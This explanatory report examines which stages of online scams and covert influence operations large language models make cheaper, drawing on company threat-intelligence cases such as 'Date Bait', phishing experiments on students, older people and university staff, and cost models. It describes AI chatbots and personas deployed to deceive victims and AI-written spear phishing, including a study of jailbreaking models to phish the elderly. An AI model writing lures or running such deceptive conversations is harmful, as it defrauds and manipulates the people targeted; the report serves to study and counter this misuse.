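# Which stages of fraud and influence operations AI makes cheaper

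## The stages of a scam and of an influence operation

Online scams and covert influence operations are both forms of organised deception. A successful scam gets a victim to hand over money. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political operators and hired marketing firms all run such operations. Both kinds of deception are far older than artificial intelligence. Swindlers used letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. More recently, scammers and influence operators have started using large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that read and write text.

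How much AI helps scammers and influence operators depends on the part of the work. An LLM can turn a Chinese speaker's message into good Spanish in seconds, but getting stolen money past a bank is a different kind of task. It therefore makes sense to divide these operations into stages, each of which must succeed before the next can begin.

### The fraud chain

A scam starts with choosing targets, such as a random block of phone numbers or people who seem lonely and well off. Next comes the first message, or lure, such as a text, a comment under someone's post or an advertisement. Delivery puts the lure in front of people, which requires phone numbers, social media accounts or advertising space. In the conversation, which can last an hour or several months, the scammer creates the feeling the scam depends on, such as affection, greed or fear. At cash-out, the victim pays and the payment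 goes through. Laundering then moves the money until its origin is hard to trace, often through money mules, people who receive stolen money in their bank accounts and pass it along.

Other writers cut the same chain into three. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied long scams that begin as a romance, and call the phases hook, line and sinker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report by the company that makes ChatGPT, introduced the ping (cold contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (extracting money). The labels line up with the six stages roughly like this:

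| Stage | What has to succeed | Gressel and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Finding people with money who may respond | Hook | Ping |
| First message | Catching their interest | Hook | Ping |
| Delivery | Reaching them at all | Hook | Ping |
| Conversation | Winning trust, or causing alarm | Line | Zing |
| Cash-out | Getting the payment made | Sinker | Sting |
| Laundering | Making the money safe to spend | Sinker | No label |

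The match is loose because the stages can overlap. A text message that offers absurdly high wages for an hour's work is both ping and zing. Scammers also keep choosing targets after the conversation starts. One former worker told Gressel and colleagues that operators had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue with that person.

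The main types of scam differ in the story the victim hears:

- **Romance scam:** an invented lover asks for more and more money, perhaps to get through a crisis.
- **Investment scam:** the victim puts money into a company or trading platform that does not exist.
- **Romance-baiting** (also called pig butchering): weeks of emotional attachment lead up to a fake investment.
- **Task scam:** the victim does trivial online work, then has to pay in to release earnings that were never real.
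- **Recovery scam:** a false lawyer or official offers to get back money lost to an earlier scam, for a fee.
- **Impersonation scam:** a false police officer demands a fine for an invented offence.
- **Gambling scam:** a fake betting site offers bonuses that the victim must pay to unlock.

One gang may run several kinds of scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time. It used its dating personas to introduce offers of cryptocurrency and gold trading. Many such networks work out of scam compounds, guarded sites where trafficked workers often write the messages. In the Poipet case, users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and some of their conversations mentioned escape attempts.

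### What the AI tools are

Developers first train an LLM to continue text, then tune it to follow instructions and hold a persona. A user can type to it in a chat window, or a programmer can connect it to other software through an API, an interface that sends it text and returns its answers automatically. With an API, a scammer doesn't need a worker to paste each of the victim's messages into a chat window and copy the reply back out. An AI agent is an LLM that someone has set up to carry out many steps by itself, such as running a chat for days, with notes on what the other person said earlier and rules for when to write again.

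Most of the criminal use that companies had found by late 2025 was much simpler than that. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT were for basic tasks like translation, and that the networks were mostly adding AI to methods they already used.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offer their models as a service and can ban a user. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has no account to close. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's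 other reports described a wider programme that ran partly on Chinese open-weight models.

### "Date Bait": one scam from end to end

In the same report, OpenAI described a network it named "Date Bait", very likely in Cambodia, that was defrauding young men in Indonesia. Its members used ordinary ChatGPT accounts manually and also ran an automated chatbot through the API, a combination OpenAI called unusual.

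The scammers chose the targets themselves. They wanted men with a taste for luxury, so they set their advertising keywords to golf, yachts and fine dining. ChatGPT wrote the lure, which was promotional text for a fictitious dating and escort service named Klub Romantis. The scammers delivered it by buying advertisements on social media.

A man who clicked reached a chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist. It asked him to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code. No member of the gang had needed to talk to him up to this point.

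On Telegram, human operators using ChatGPT shared the receptionist's role with API-driven automation, and the conversation became more romantic and more explicit. The man then received an invitation to a dating platform called LoveCode or SexAction. There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing missions and winning prizes.

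Once he seemed to trust the receptionist, the gang passed him to a "mentor", a person who used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages. The mentor pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks: buying a VIP card, supporting a "chosen girl" in a competition, and paying a hotel deposit. He paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. OpenAI counts these payments as part of the zing, but in the six-stage scheme they are the start of cash-out.

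The sting was a final, larger demand, which the scammers called the "kill". They invented fees to justify it, such as a "verification deposit". In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data-processing error and promised him a bonus if he did. (The sum is roughly $1,200; the $12,000 in OpenAI's caption looks like a misplaced decimal point.) ChatGPT produced daily reports listing a "kill" value for each target, but the scammers calculated the values. When a victim had sent all he could, they blocked him and marked the case closed. OpenAI's account does not cover where the money went next.

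The gang also used ChatGPT in the office to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and to track the performance of departments such as Lead Generation and Reception Team. At least one user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

"Date Bait" used automation most at the start and less as the sums grew. Other operators divide the work differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio whose fake dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. They carried on conversations on their own, and the studio hired gig workers for what the software could not do, mainly live video calls and following users back on social media.

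### The influence chain

An influence operation begins with planning, when its staff choose an audience, a theme and an intended result. They then produce content, from one-line comments to whole articles, and set up accounts (the personas, pages and websites that will carry it). Distribution gets the content seen. The goal is persuasion, which happens only if someone who sees the content thinks or acts differently afterwards. Hiding the sponsor is listed last but happens at every stage, starting with the use of a VPN to disguise where the first prompt came from.

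Anthropic found nearly every stage of an influence operation in one product, a platform for manipulating elections that it linked to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. The main target was Malaysia. For planning, the operators fed in census and electoral data and profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Their content included dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which carried real reporting rewritten by an LLM. They had about a thousand fake accounts on X, each with a warm-up period before use so that it would look established. For distribution, they could set how many artificial views a post or account should get, and one request, on behalf of the sitting prime minister, was for a million. They also hid the origins of articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets by republishing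 them as independent Malaysian journalism. The only stage missing is persuasion, as Anthropic found no evidence that the material had reached authentic communities.

That gap is common, and it is partly a problem of measurement. A scammer knows whether the victim paid, but it is much harder to find out whether a reader changed her mind. Analysts therefore tend to measure spread, usually with the Breakout Scale, which was published in 2020 by the investigator Ben Nimmo, who also co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 report. The scale has six categories. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that it is based on whether an operation stays on one platform or spreads across several, and whether it stays in one community or reaches many.

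1. **Category One:** one platform and no breakout. The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which put out comments and cartoons on X, belongs here.
2. **Category Two:** several platforms, but little sign that real people pick the content up. Anthropic put a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites here. It had published at least 8,913 articles, most of them to almost no response.
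3. **Category Three:** several communities on several platforms.
4. **Category Four:** breakout into mainstream media.
5. **Category Five:** amplification by prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities.
6. **Category Six:** a policy response, or a call for violence.

OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating in October 2026 to a Russian operation called "Dark Clark", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for.

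A higher rating on this scale does not necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI placed "No Bell", a probably Russian operation aimed at Africa, at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had printed its articles, although its largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. The content farm "Fish Food" got a lower rating, the top of Category Three, even though it supplied content to the Russian network Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek virality but fails for those that do not need wide exposure, such as fake personas that build relationships inside a community. LLMs are good at the patient conversation this takes, so this weakness may come to matter more.

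### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the detail on how criminals and propagandists use AI comes from threat intelligence reports, in which companies describe malicious activity they have found and disrupted. An AI company can read an operator's prompts, drafts and internal paperwork, sometimes before the operation has launched. But Anthropic says it can't see what happens in an influence operation after it goes live, and no AI company sees a scammer's bank account. The figures for "Date Bait", hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, come from what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify them. People who write to impress a boss or a client have reason to exaggerate, and Bot Mutiny reports that the "Dark Clark" operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior.

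The reported cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found and says they are not typical misuse, so we can learn little from counting them about how common any kind of misuse is. Each company sees mainly the use of its own models, but operators can use models from several companies. The person behind "No Bell", for example, appears to have used Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT. The reports also leave out gangs that use no AI, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of fraud depends on it.

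The 145 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed could describe who did which job, with what tools and under what threats, none of which can be seen in a chat log. The researchers reached them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts in Southeast Asia, and 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. A worker whose job was to befriend strangers knows little about money laundering, and evidence from a compound in Myanmar may not apply to a lone fraudster in Lagos.

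Unlike either of these sources, experiments can compare AI with people under the same conditions, but they usually measure only one stage. In a trial by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with a human partner and an LLM agent, believing both to be human. The final test was whether they would install a harmless app at the partner's request. This is a fair test of the conversation stage but weaker evidence about cash-out, since nobody asked the volunteers for money. The human partners also had six hours of training, while a compound worker may have months of practice.

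Payment data come from banks, victims' complaints and cryptocurrency tracing. They are the best evidence of whether a scam worked, because they record money that moved, but they seldom show how the scam was carried out. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. That total would be the same whether trafficked workers or software had written the messages.

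## How a saving at one stage changes the whole operation

When a gang halves its wage bill, the effect depends on its other costs and on how it uses the saving. The cut does not necessarily double its profit, and the gang may not take any more money from its victims.

### A worked example

A scam's finances fit on one line:

Profit = payments × (1 − f) − contact cost − conversation cost − fixed cost

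Payments are the money victims send, and f is the share of it that the gang loses to launderers' fees, frozen transfers and refunds to victims. Contact cost covers the first message and its delivery. Conversation cost covers the exchange with everyone who replies. Fixed cost is what the gang pays regardless of how many people it contacts, such as rent and managers' salaries.

The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a gang contacts 100,000 people at 5 cents each, which costs $5,000. Of these, 2,000 reply, and handling each reply costs $20 in workers' time, for a total of $40,000. Twenty people pay $10,000 each, or $200,000 altogether. If f, the share of this money that the gang loses, is 20%, the gang keeps $160,000. After contact costs, labor and $30,000 in fixed costs, its profit is $85,000.

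Now an LLM takes over most of the talking and cuts the cost of conversation by 90%, from $40,000 to $4,000. Profit rises to $121,000. The harm to victims hasn't changed, since the same twenty people still lose a total of $200,000.

Suppose next that banks get better at stopping transfers, and f rises to 60%. Profit drops to $41,000, less than half of what the gang made before it had AI. Each percentage point of f costs the gang $2,000, so a rise of 18 points is enough to cancel everything it saved on conversation.

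The general rule is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer speed in 1967. If one part of a job accounts for a share p of the total cost and becomes s times cheaper, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times cheaper. In the example, conversation accounts for $40,000 of the $75,000 in running costs, or 53%. Making it ten times cheaper makes the operation 1.9 times cheaper. Even if conversation were free, the operation would be only 2.1 times cheaper, or 1.5 times if we also count the $40,000 lost to laundering and freezes as a cost.

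Real scams may be more exposed than this. Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of scam labour is conversational work, and the trust-building phase is typically the longest part of a romance-baiting scam, as Wired's *AI scammers are better at building trust than humans* (2026) notes. But labour is only one of the gang's costs, and f is deducted from its takings whether a person or an AI does the talking.

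A 90% saving is plausible. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play the seller in a scam that offers free furniture and then asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. The seller's side of the chats cost under half a cent per payment with the four cheapest models and about 13 cents with the most expensive. The buyers were also models, designed to be persuadable, and they usually paid within three or four turns. A month-long romance scam on a suspicious person would cost more, but it would have to cost hundreds of times more to reach the $2 per reply assumed above.

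### Which replies are worth answering

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. A gang with cheap conversation has a reason to do more of it.

In the example, a successful scam brings in $8,000 after losses. A reply is worth pursuing when the chance of payment times $8,000 is more than the conversation costs. That chance has to be above one in 400 if a conversation costs $20, but only above one in 4,000 if it costs $2. The lower cost makes it worth pursuing people the gang used to ignore because they had little money or seemed wary.

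Suppose a less selective lure draws another 5,000 replies from people who each have a one-in-1,000 chance of paying. Five of them will pay, bringing in $40,000. When each conversation cost $20, talking to all 5,000 would have cost $100,000 and the gang would have lost $60,000. At $2 each, the conversations cost $10,000 and the gang makes $30,000. Its profit is now $151,000, and AI has made the public worse off for the first time, because the gang has 25 victims instead of 20.

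If f is 60%, a payment is worth $4,000 to the gang and the threshold doubles to 0.05%. Better controls at the bank therefore keep some people from being targeted at all.

### Why scammers send implausible lures

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley worked out this trade-off in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Most people find emails about a secret African fortune comical, and "Nigeria" is practically a synonym for fraud. Yet 51% of the scam emails collected on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named a different West African country, even though the scammers could surely have lied about the location too.

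Herley's answer is that sending the email costs almost nothing, while dealing with a reply takes labour. The scammer wastes that labour on people who reply, correspond for a while and then back out when asked for money. Herley calls them false positives, the term doctors use for healthy patients who test positive for an illness. An absurd story puts these people off before they reply. A more believable email would bring in more replies and more victims, but the scammer would earn less because he would spend so much time on people who never pay.

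The argument can be put exactly. Let d be the share of people who would pay if pursued, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing anyone. Pursuing everybody makes money only if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

d > C / (G + C)

In the worked example C is $20 and G is $7,980, which gives the 0.25% threshold again.

When d is below that level, the scammer has to sort good prospects from bad ones, and no sorting method is perfect. Herley considers a method that ranks a good prospect above a bad one 90% of the time, with a gain nine times the cost. If one person in ten is a good prospect, the scammer makes the most money by pursuing 82% of the good prospects and 18% of the bad ones. If only one in a hundred is, the best choice is 34% of the good and 1.3% of the bad. Good prospects are ten times rarer in the second case, but the number of victims falls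 by a factor of 24, because finding most of the people who would have paid would cost too much.

Cheaper conversation reverses this. If C falls to a tenth of its value in the one-in-a-hundred case and nothing else changes, the scammer should now pursue about 80% of the good prospects and 17% of the bad ones, on the same curve. The number of victims more than doubles, and the number of conversations rises about elevenfold, so the scammer's total spending on conversation stays roughly the same. An investigator who looked only at that spending might wrongly conclude that AI had changed nothing.

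Lures should also become less absurd, because the scammer no longer needs to scare off doubters. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted this in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, a few months after ChatGPT came out. They expected many more people to fall for a subtle and flexible scammer than for a Nigerian king with a billion dollars to give away.

A low cost per attempt (C) also makes fraud less risky. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each costs $20, a scammer who starts with $10,000 has, by Herley's calculation, about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $2 per attempt, $10,000 pays for 5,000 attempts and the risk drops below 1%. This helps newcomers most, because established gangs can already afford a long run of failures.

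Herley may have been wrong about the Nigerian emails themselves. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps most of the absurd ones come from poor beginners who copy an easy format and rarely earn anything, while a few better-written emails make the money. In that case the wording isn't a clever filter. The threshold would still apply, because it requires only that replies take some effort to handle.

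### Why most people escape

The same arithmetic helps explain why most internet users get through a year unharmed despite poor security habits. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) observe that a criminal who attacks en masse must profit on average across all targets. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally help a criminal get into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. The cost of researching everyone else therefore protects people with terrible passwords.

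Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets from those that take effort for each person. The second kind used to reach far fewer people for the same money. Roitzsch's slides on that paper, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), give the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. For that amount, an attacker who spent an hour on each person at the minimum wage could reach 386 people. Even if personalising the spam had made recipients 4.5 times as likely to respond, it would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email.

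The cost of using LLMs falls between these two. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had models search half a million emails from 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron for secrets that a criminal could use. The cheapest models did it for $60 to $100, or between 40 and 67 cents per employee. That is far less than an hour's wage but still thousands of times too much for bulk spam. Criminals can therefore afford to give individual attention to targets worth a few dollars on average, who used to be protected by the cost of such attention. The criminal still needs access to the mailbox and a way to make money from its contents.

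### When a stage has a fixed capacity

Both Amdahl's law and Herley's threshold take for granted that the gang can buy more of whatever it needs. Sometimes it can't.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the example of bank password theft. Criminals could steal huge numbers of passwords, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers they discover, so the thieves needed money mules to send the money on irreversibly. Each mule could handle only one or two transfers. The need to recruit mules therefore limited the business, and stolen passwords sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) similarly assumes that when cash-out accounts have to pass an identity check, the hundredth costs as much to get as the first.

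If the gang in the worked example has enough accounts for exactly twenty payments a month, it still saves $36,000 on conversation, but it can't collect money from the five extra victims. It would do better to use its cheap conversation to look for richer victims, since a $20,000 payment may use no more of its account capacity than a $10,000 one. It would also pay much more for another account, because a lack of accounts is now what prevents it from making the next $8,000.

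*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scammer who has 50 mule accounts and cannot replace them. Some of the scammer's contacts are AI agents that pose as victims, get the scammer to reveal an account and report it, which makes the account useless. All 16 scaling runs ended when the scammer ran out of accounts.

Contacting people eight times faster only made the operation end sooner, after 0.08 days instead of 0.68. Making conversation eight times cheaper raised profit per contact from 29.3 to 40.1 in the model's units, but total profit fell by about 2%. Because conversations cost less, the scammer was less willing to abandon doubtful ones and revealed accounts to the fake victims more often. As a result, the accounts lasted for only 543 contacts instead of 758.

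The simulation demonstrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. Satyam and colleagues assumed most of the parameters, and in their model a gang loses an account only when an AI agent exposes it. A real gang that can buy 50 new accounts every morning would profit from working eight times faster. The simulation does establish that the value of cheap conversation depends on how quickly the gang can replace whatever it is short of.

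Skilled people can also be scarce. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, divides fraud into six stages and finds that a small group of users who connect the stages produces most of the useful material. Generative AI has so far spread through these same users and has not enabled others to bypass them.

### Cheaper, more effective or more numerous

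People who say that AI "boosts" fraud may mean that it makes scams cheaper to run, that it makes them more effective, or that it makes them more numerous. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) has all of these in one passage, where AI lets scammers expand their operations, makes scams more convincing and lowers the barriers to running one. Anthropic measures what AI adds to an attacker's work by its speed, scale and depth. They are worth keeping apart because they have quite different effects on victims, as the illustrative gang shows:

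| Change to the original operation | Victims | Payments | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $200,000 | $85,000 |
| Conversation costs 90% less | 20 | $200,000 | $121,000 |
| The same, and f rises to 60% | 20 | $200,000 | $41,000 |
| Conversation costs 90% less, and the gang pursues 5,000 weaker replies | 25 | $250,000 | $151,000 |
| 1.5% of replies lead to payment instead of 1% | 30 | $300,000 | $165,000 |
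| Twice as many contacts, with the same response | 40 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

The gang can increase its profit by cutting costs, persuading more of the people who reply, or getting more money from each victim. Raising the success rate from 1% to 1.5% is worth $80,000 to this gang, more than twice as much as cutting the cost of conversation by 90%. Evidence that an LLM wins more trust than a human worker would therefore be more alarming than evidence that it costs less, if that trust leads to payments.

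The last row, which looks best for the gang, also requires the most from the other stages. Doubling the contacts takes twice as many phone numbers or advertisements, twice as many accounts to receive the money, and another 100,000 people who respond as well as the first 100,000. If the new people respond less well, or if the accounts run out, the gang pays for the contacts without getting the profit.

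The number of scams can also grow because more people become scammers, which is likely if AI replaces skills that beginners lack. The total harm then grows more slowly than the number of scammers. *Small World*, a theoretical paper on criminals who compete for the same population, shows that several criminals together always extract less than one could alone, and that the shortfall is largest when good victims are rare. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, users speculate that the growing volume of AI-assisted fraud is using up the supply of new victims. Although nobody in the forums measured this, their speculation fits the theory.

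### The same model for influence operations

An influence operation has no payments to put in the first line of the model. Its return is the number of people it persuades for each dollar:

People persuaded per dollar = (people reached × share persuaded) / (content cost + distribution cost + fixed cost)

In another invented example, a campaign spends $20,000 on content, $60,000 on accounts and distribution, and $20,000 on planning and managers. It reaches a million people and changes the minds of one in a thousand, so it spends $100 for each of the 1,000 people it persuades.

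If AI cuts the cost of content by 90%, the cost per person persuaded falls from $100 to $82. If the sponsor instead keeps spending $20,000 on content and gets ten times as much, the cost per person stays at $100 unless the extra content reaches new people or persuades a larger share of them. If the sponsor moves the $18,000 saving into distribution and reach grows in line with spending, the campaign persuades 1,300 people at about $77 each. Content that was twice as persuasive would lower the cost to $50 per person, even with no saving on production.

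The main difference from fraud is that an influence campaign doesn't have to pay for itself. Herley applies the profit constraint only to attackers who want money, and Carlini and colleagues exclude governments from their analysis because a state that attempts a sophisticated attack already has all the resources it needs. A government can run a campaign for years at $100 or $10,000 per person persuaded without ever having to break even. Cheap content probably matters more to a small political group or a marketing firm on a fixed fee, for whom $18,000 may determine whether the campaign happens.

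Because persuasion is hard to measure and articles are easy to count, the manager of an influence campaign may well spend the saving on more articles, even when distribution is the bottleneck.

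## Finding targets and writing the first message

A fraud begins with a list of people and a message to send them. Language models have made writing fluently in a foreign language almost free, which affects who can run a scam and in which countries. They have also made tailoring a message to one person cheap. Researchers have tested tailoring more often than foreign-language writing, but it is less clear how much criminals gain from it.

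### Where the names come from

Scammers can buy lists of phone numbers and email addresses, including lists of people who have already lost money to a scam. They can also use data that other criminals have stolen, or search social media profiles and employers' websites. Some advertise and wait for targets to respond, as "Date Bait" did with ads aimed at men interested in golf and yachts. In that case the advertising system does most of the selecting, and a language model adds little beyond the wording.

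A model is more useful when the scammer starts with only a list of contacts, because it can look people up. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. It found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of 7,741 employees (52%), and nothing to tailor a message with for the rest. The share is probably lower for the general public, because university staff have web pages and publications.

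Stolen data can reveal much more than a public profile. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used Claude to analyse data stolen by malware and build profiles of the victims from their browsing. Such data can cover thousands of people, most of them of no use to the thief, and takes a long time to sort by hand. The Enron experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests that a model can do this kind of reading for less than a dollar per person. Herley's argument implies that such sorting should be profitable, but the Anthropic case shows only that one criminal thought profiling was worth trying. We don't know whether it increased his victims' losses.

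### The experiment behind "54% against 12%"

Most experiments on first messages use phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click a link or give away information. Researchers like phishing emails because they can count clicks without taking anyone's money. A spear-phishing email is a phishing email tailored to its recipient.

The most quoted result is that 54% of people clicked on AI-written spear-phishing emails, against 12% for ordinary ones. It comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants named their university and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers then assigned them at random to four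 groups:

| Group | What each person received | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A spam email, toned down until mail programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human expert | One handwritten invitation to join a research project, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| Automated AI | An individual email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a profile compiled by GPT-4o | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the profile or the text | 56% |

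Judging by these percentages, three people clicked in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. With so few people, the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. That is enough to conclude that they did better than the spam, but not that AI matches human experts, because the study could easily have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

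The gap between 54% and 12% also doesn't measure the effect of AI, or even of tailoring, because the human expert's email did just as well without AI and was identical for everyone in its group. It offered students a research position, which many of them presumably wanted, so much of the gap may come from replacing reworked spam with a relevant offer. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to do worse with a larger and more varied group, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

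Without human help, the model produced accurate and useful research on 88% of the participants. For another 8% it found the right person but little information, and for 4% it described somebody else. The participants had stated their affiliation and field, which made it easier to distinguish them from other people with the same name. In the group with human help, the researchers corrected the profile in 8% of cases and the text in 48%, but most of the edits to the text changed only a word or two.

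Researching one person by hand took about 23 minutes and writing the email took another ten, although the team timed this on only four targets. When AI did both tasks, checking and correcting its work took less than three minutes. The fully automated version cost about four cents per email. The team estimated that building the tool took 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the 2024 paper. It reports the same click rates from the same 101 people, so it is not a replication.

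*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an earlier experiment by the same team on 112 people. Emails written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, and emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules drew 69–79%. The AI emails did improve in the 2024 study, but AI caught up with the experts partly because the click rate for the human emails fell from at least 69% to 54%.

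### The test on older people

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California, in collaboration with Reuters. The volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a computer club, and had agreed to take part in a study about email. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link. Each person received up to three emails, so the rate per email was lower, at 4.5% (12 of 268).

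The test had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether AI-written emails work better on older people than other emails do. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone (Reuters, 2025), which probably raised the rate. On the other hand, people who know they are in a study of emails may be more careful than usual.

Emails from Meta AI drew eight of the 12 clicks, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. The test used only nine emails, so the difference may come from the stories in them rather than the models, and Reuters notes that the test was not designed to compare chatbots.

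For comparison, the security company Proofpoint told Reuters that 5.8% of the millions of test emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 succeeded. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches gives a median of 1.4% for such tests, according to Keepnet, which sells security training. Click rates depend so much on the people and the story that a percentage means little unless a similar group received a different email at the same time.

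### A larger test of tailoring

Czybik and colleagues made such a comparison as part of the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, so staff knew that test emails would arrive in the following weeks. For some staff, small open-weight models read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile, chose a suitable invented sender and wrote an email, typically a conference invitation or a proposal to collaborate. Other staff got a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password message written by a person.

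The headline result is that 10.0% clicked on the AI-tailored emails and 3.9% on the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues report a 2.74-fold increase, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the Berlin institute where some of them work, gives 2.4. Both figures overstate what tailoring achieved, because most of the generic emails went to staff without any public information, who clicked less on everything. The counts in the paper allow a fairer comparison:

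| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-tailored | Public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | Public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | Public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | Public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by AI | No public information | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by a person | No public information | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

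(The rate for AI-tailored emails is 10.4% here because it is a share of delivered emails. The paper's 10.0% is a share of emails sent.)

Among staff with public information, 5.9% clicked on the generic emails, so AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. This effect is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance, but it is well below the "almost triples" in the paper's abstract. Some of it may also come from the difference in topic between a conference invitation and a password message.

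A senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who tailored emails by hand, did more than twice as well as the models. The researcher had the same kind of public information and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each target. At least two differences might explain why the 2024 experiment found a tie instead. The models here were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the human emails were individually tailored, unlike those of Heiding and colleagues. In a small trial with ChatGPT, Czybik and colleagues got better profiles than their own models had produced, so a criminal with a stronger model could probably beat 10%.

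More information about a target did not help the models. Their emails got clicks from over 12% of people with short or medium-length profiles but only 6.3% of those with the longest. When a model had many facts, it tended to paraphrase them and stray from the person's work, which made the email vaguer. People with long profiles may also be warier, although responses to the generic emails were only weak evidence of that.

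A survey points to a similar limit. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 American workers using four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. Each extra level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, a difference of about seven points between the least detail and the most. Details that fitted a person's job helped, while wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. The workers had supplied the facts themselves and knew the emails were fake, so the survey measured their opinions of the emails, not how they would respond in a real inbox. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which based its emails on public social media posts, likewise measured how suspicious they looked, because sending them to the people concerned would have been hard to justify ethically.

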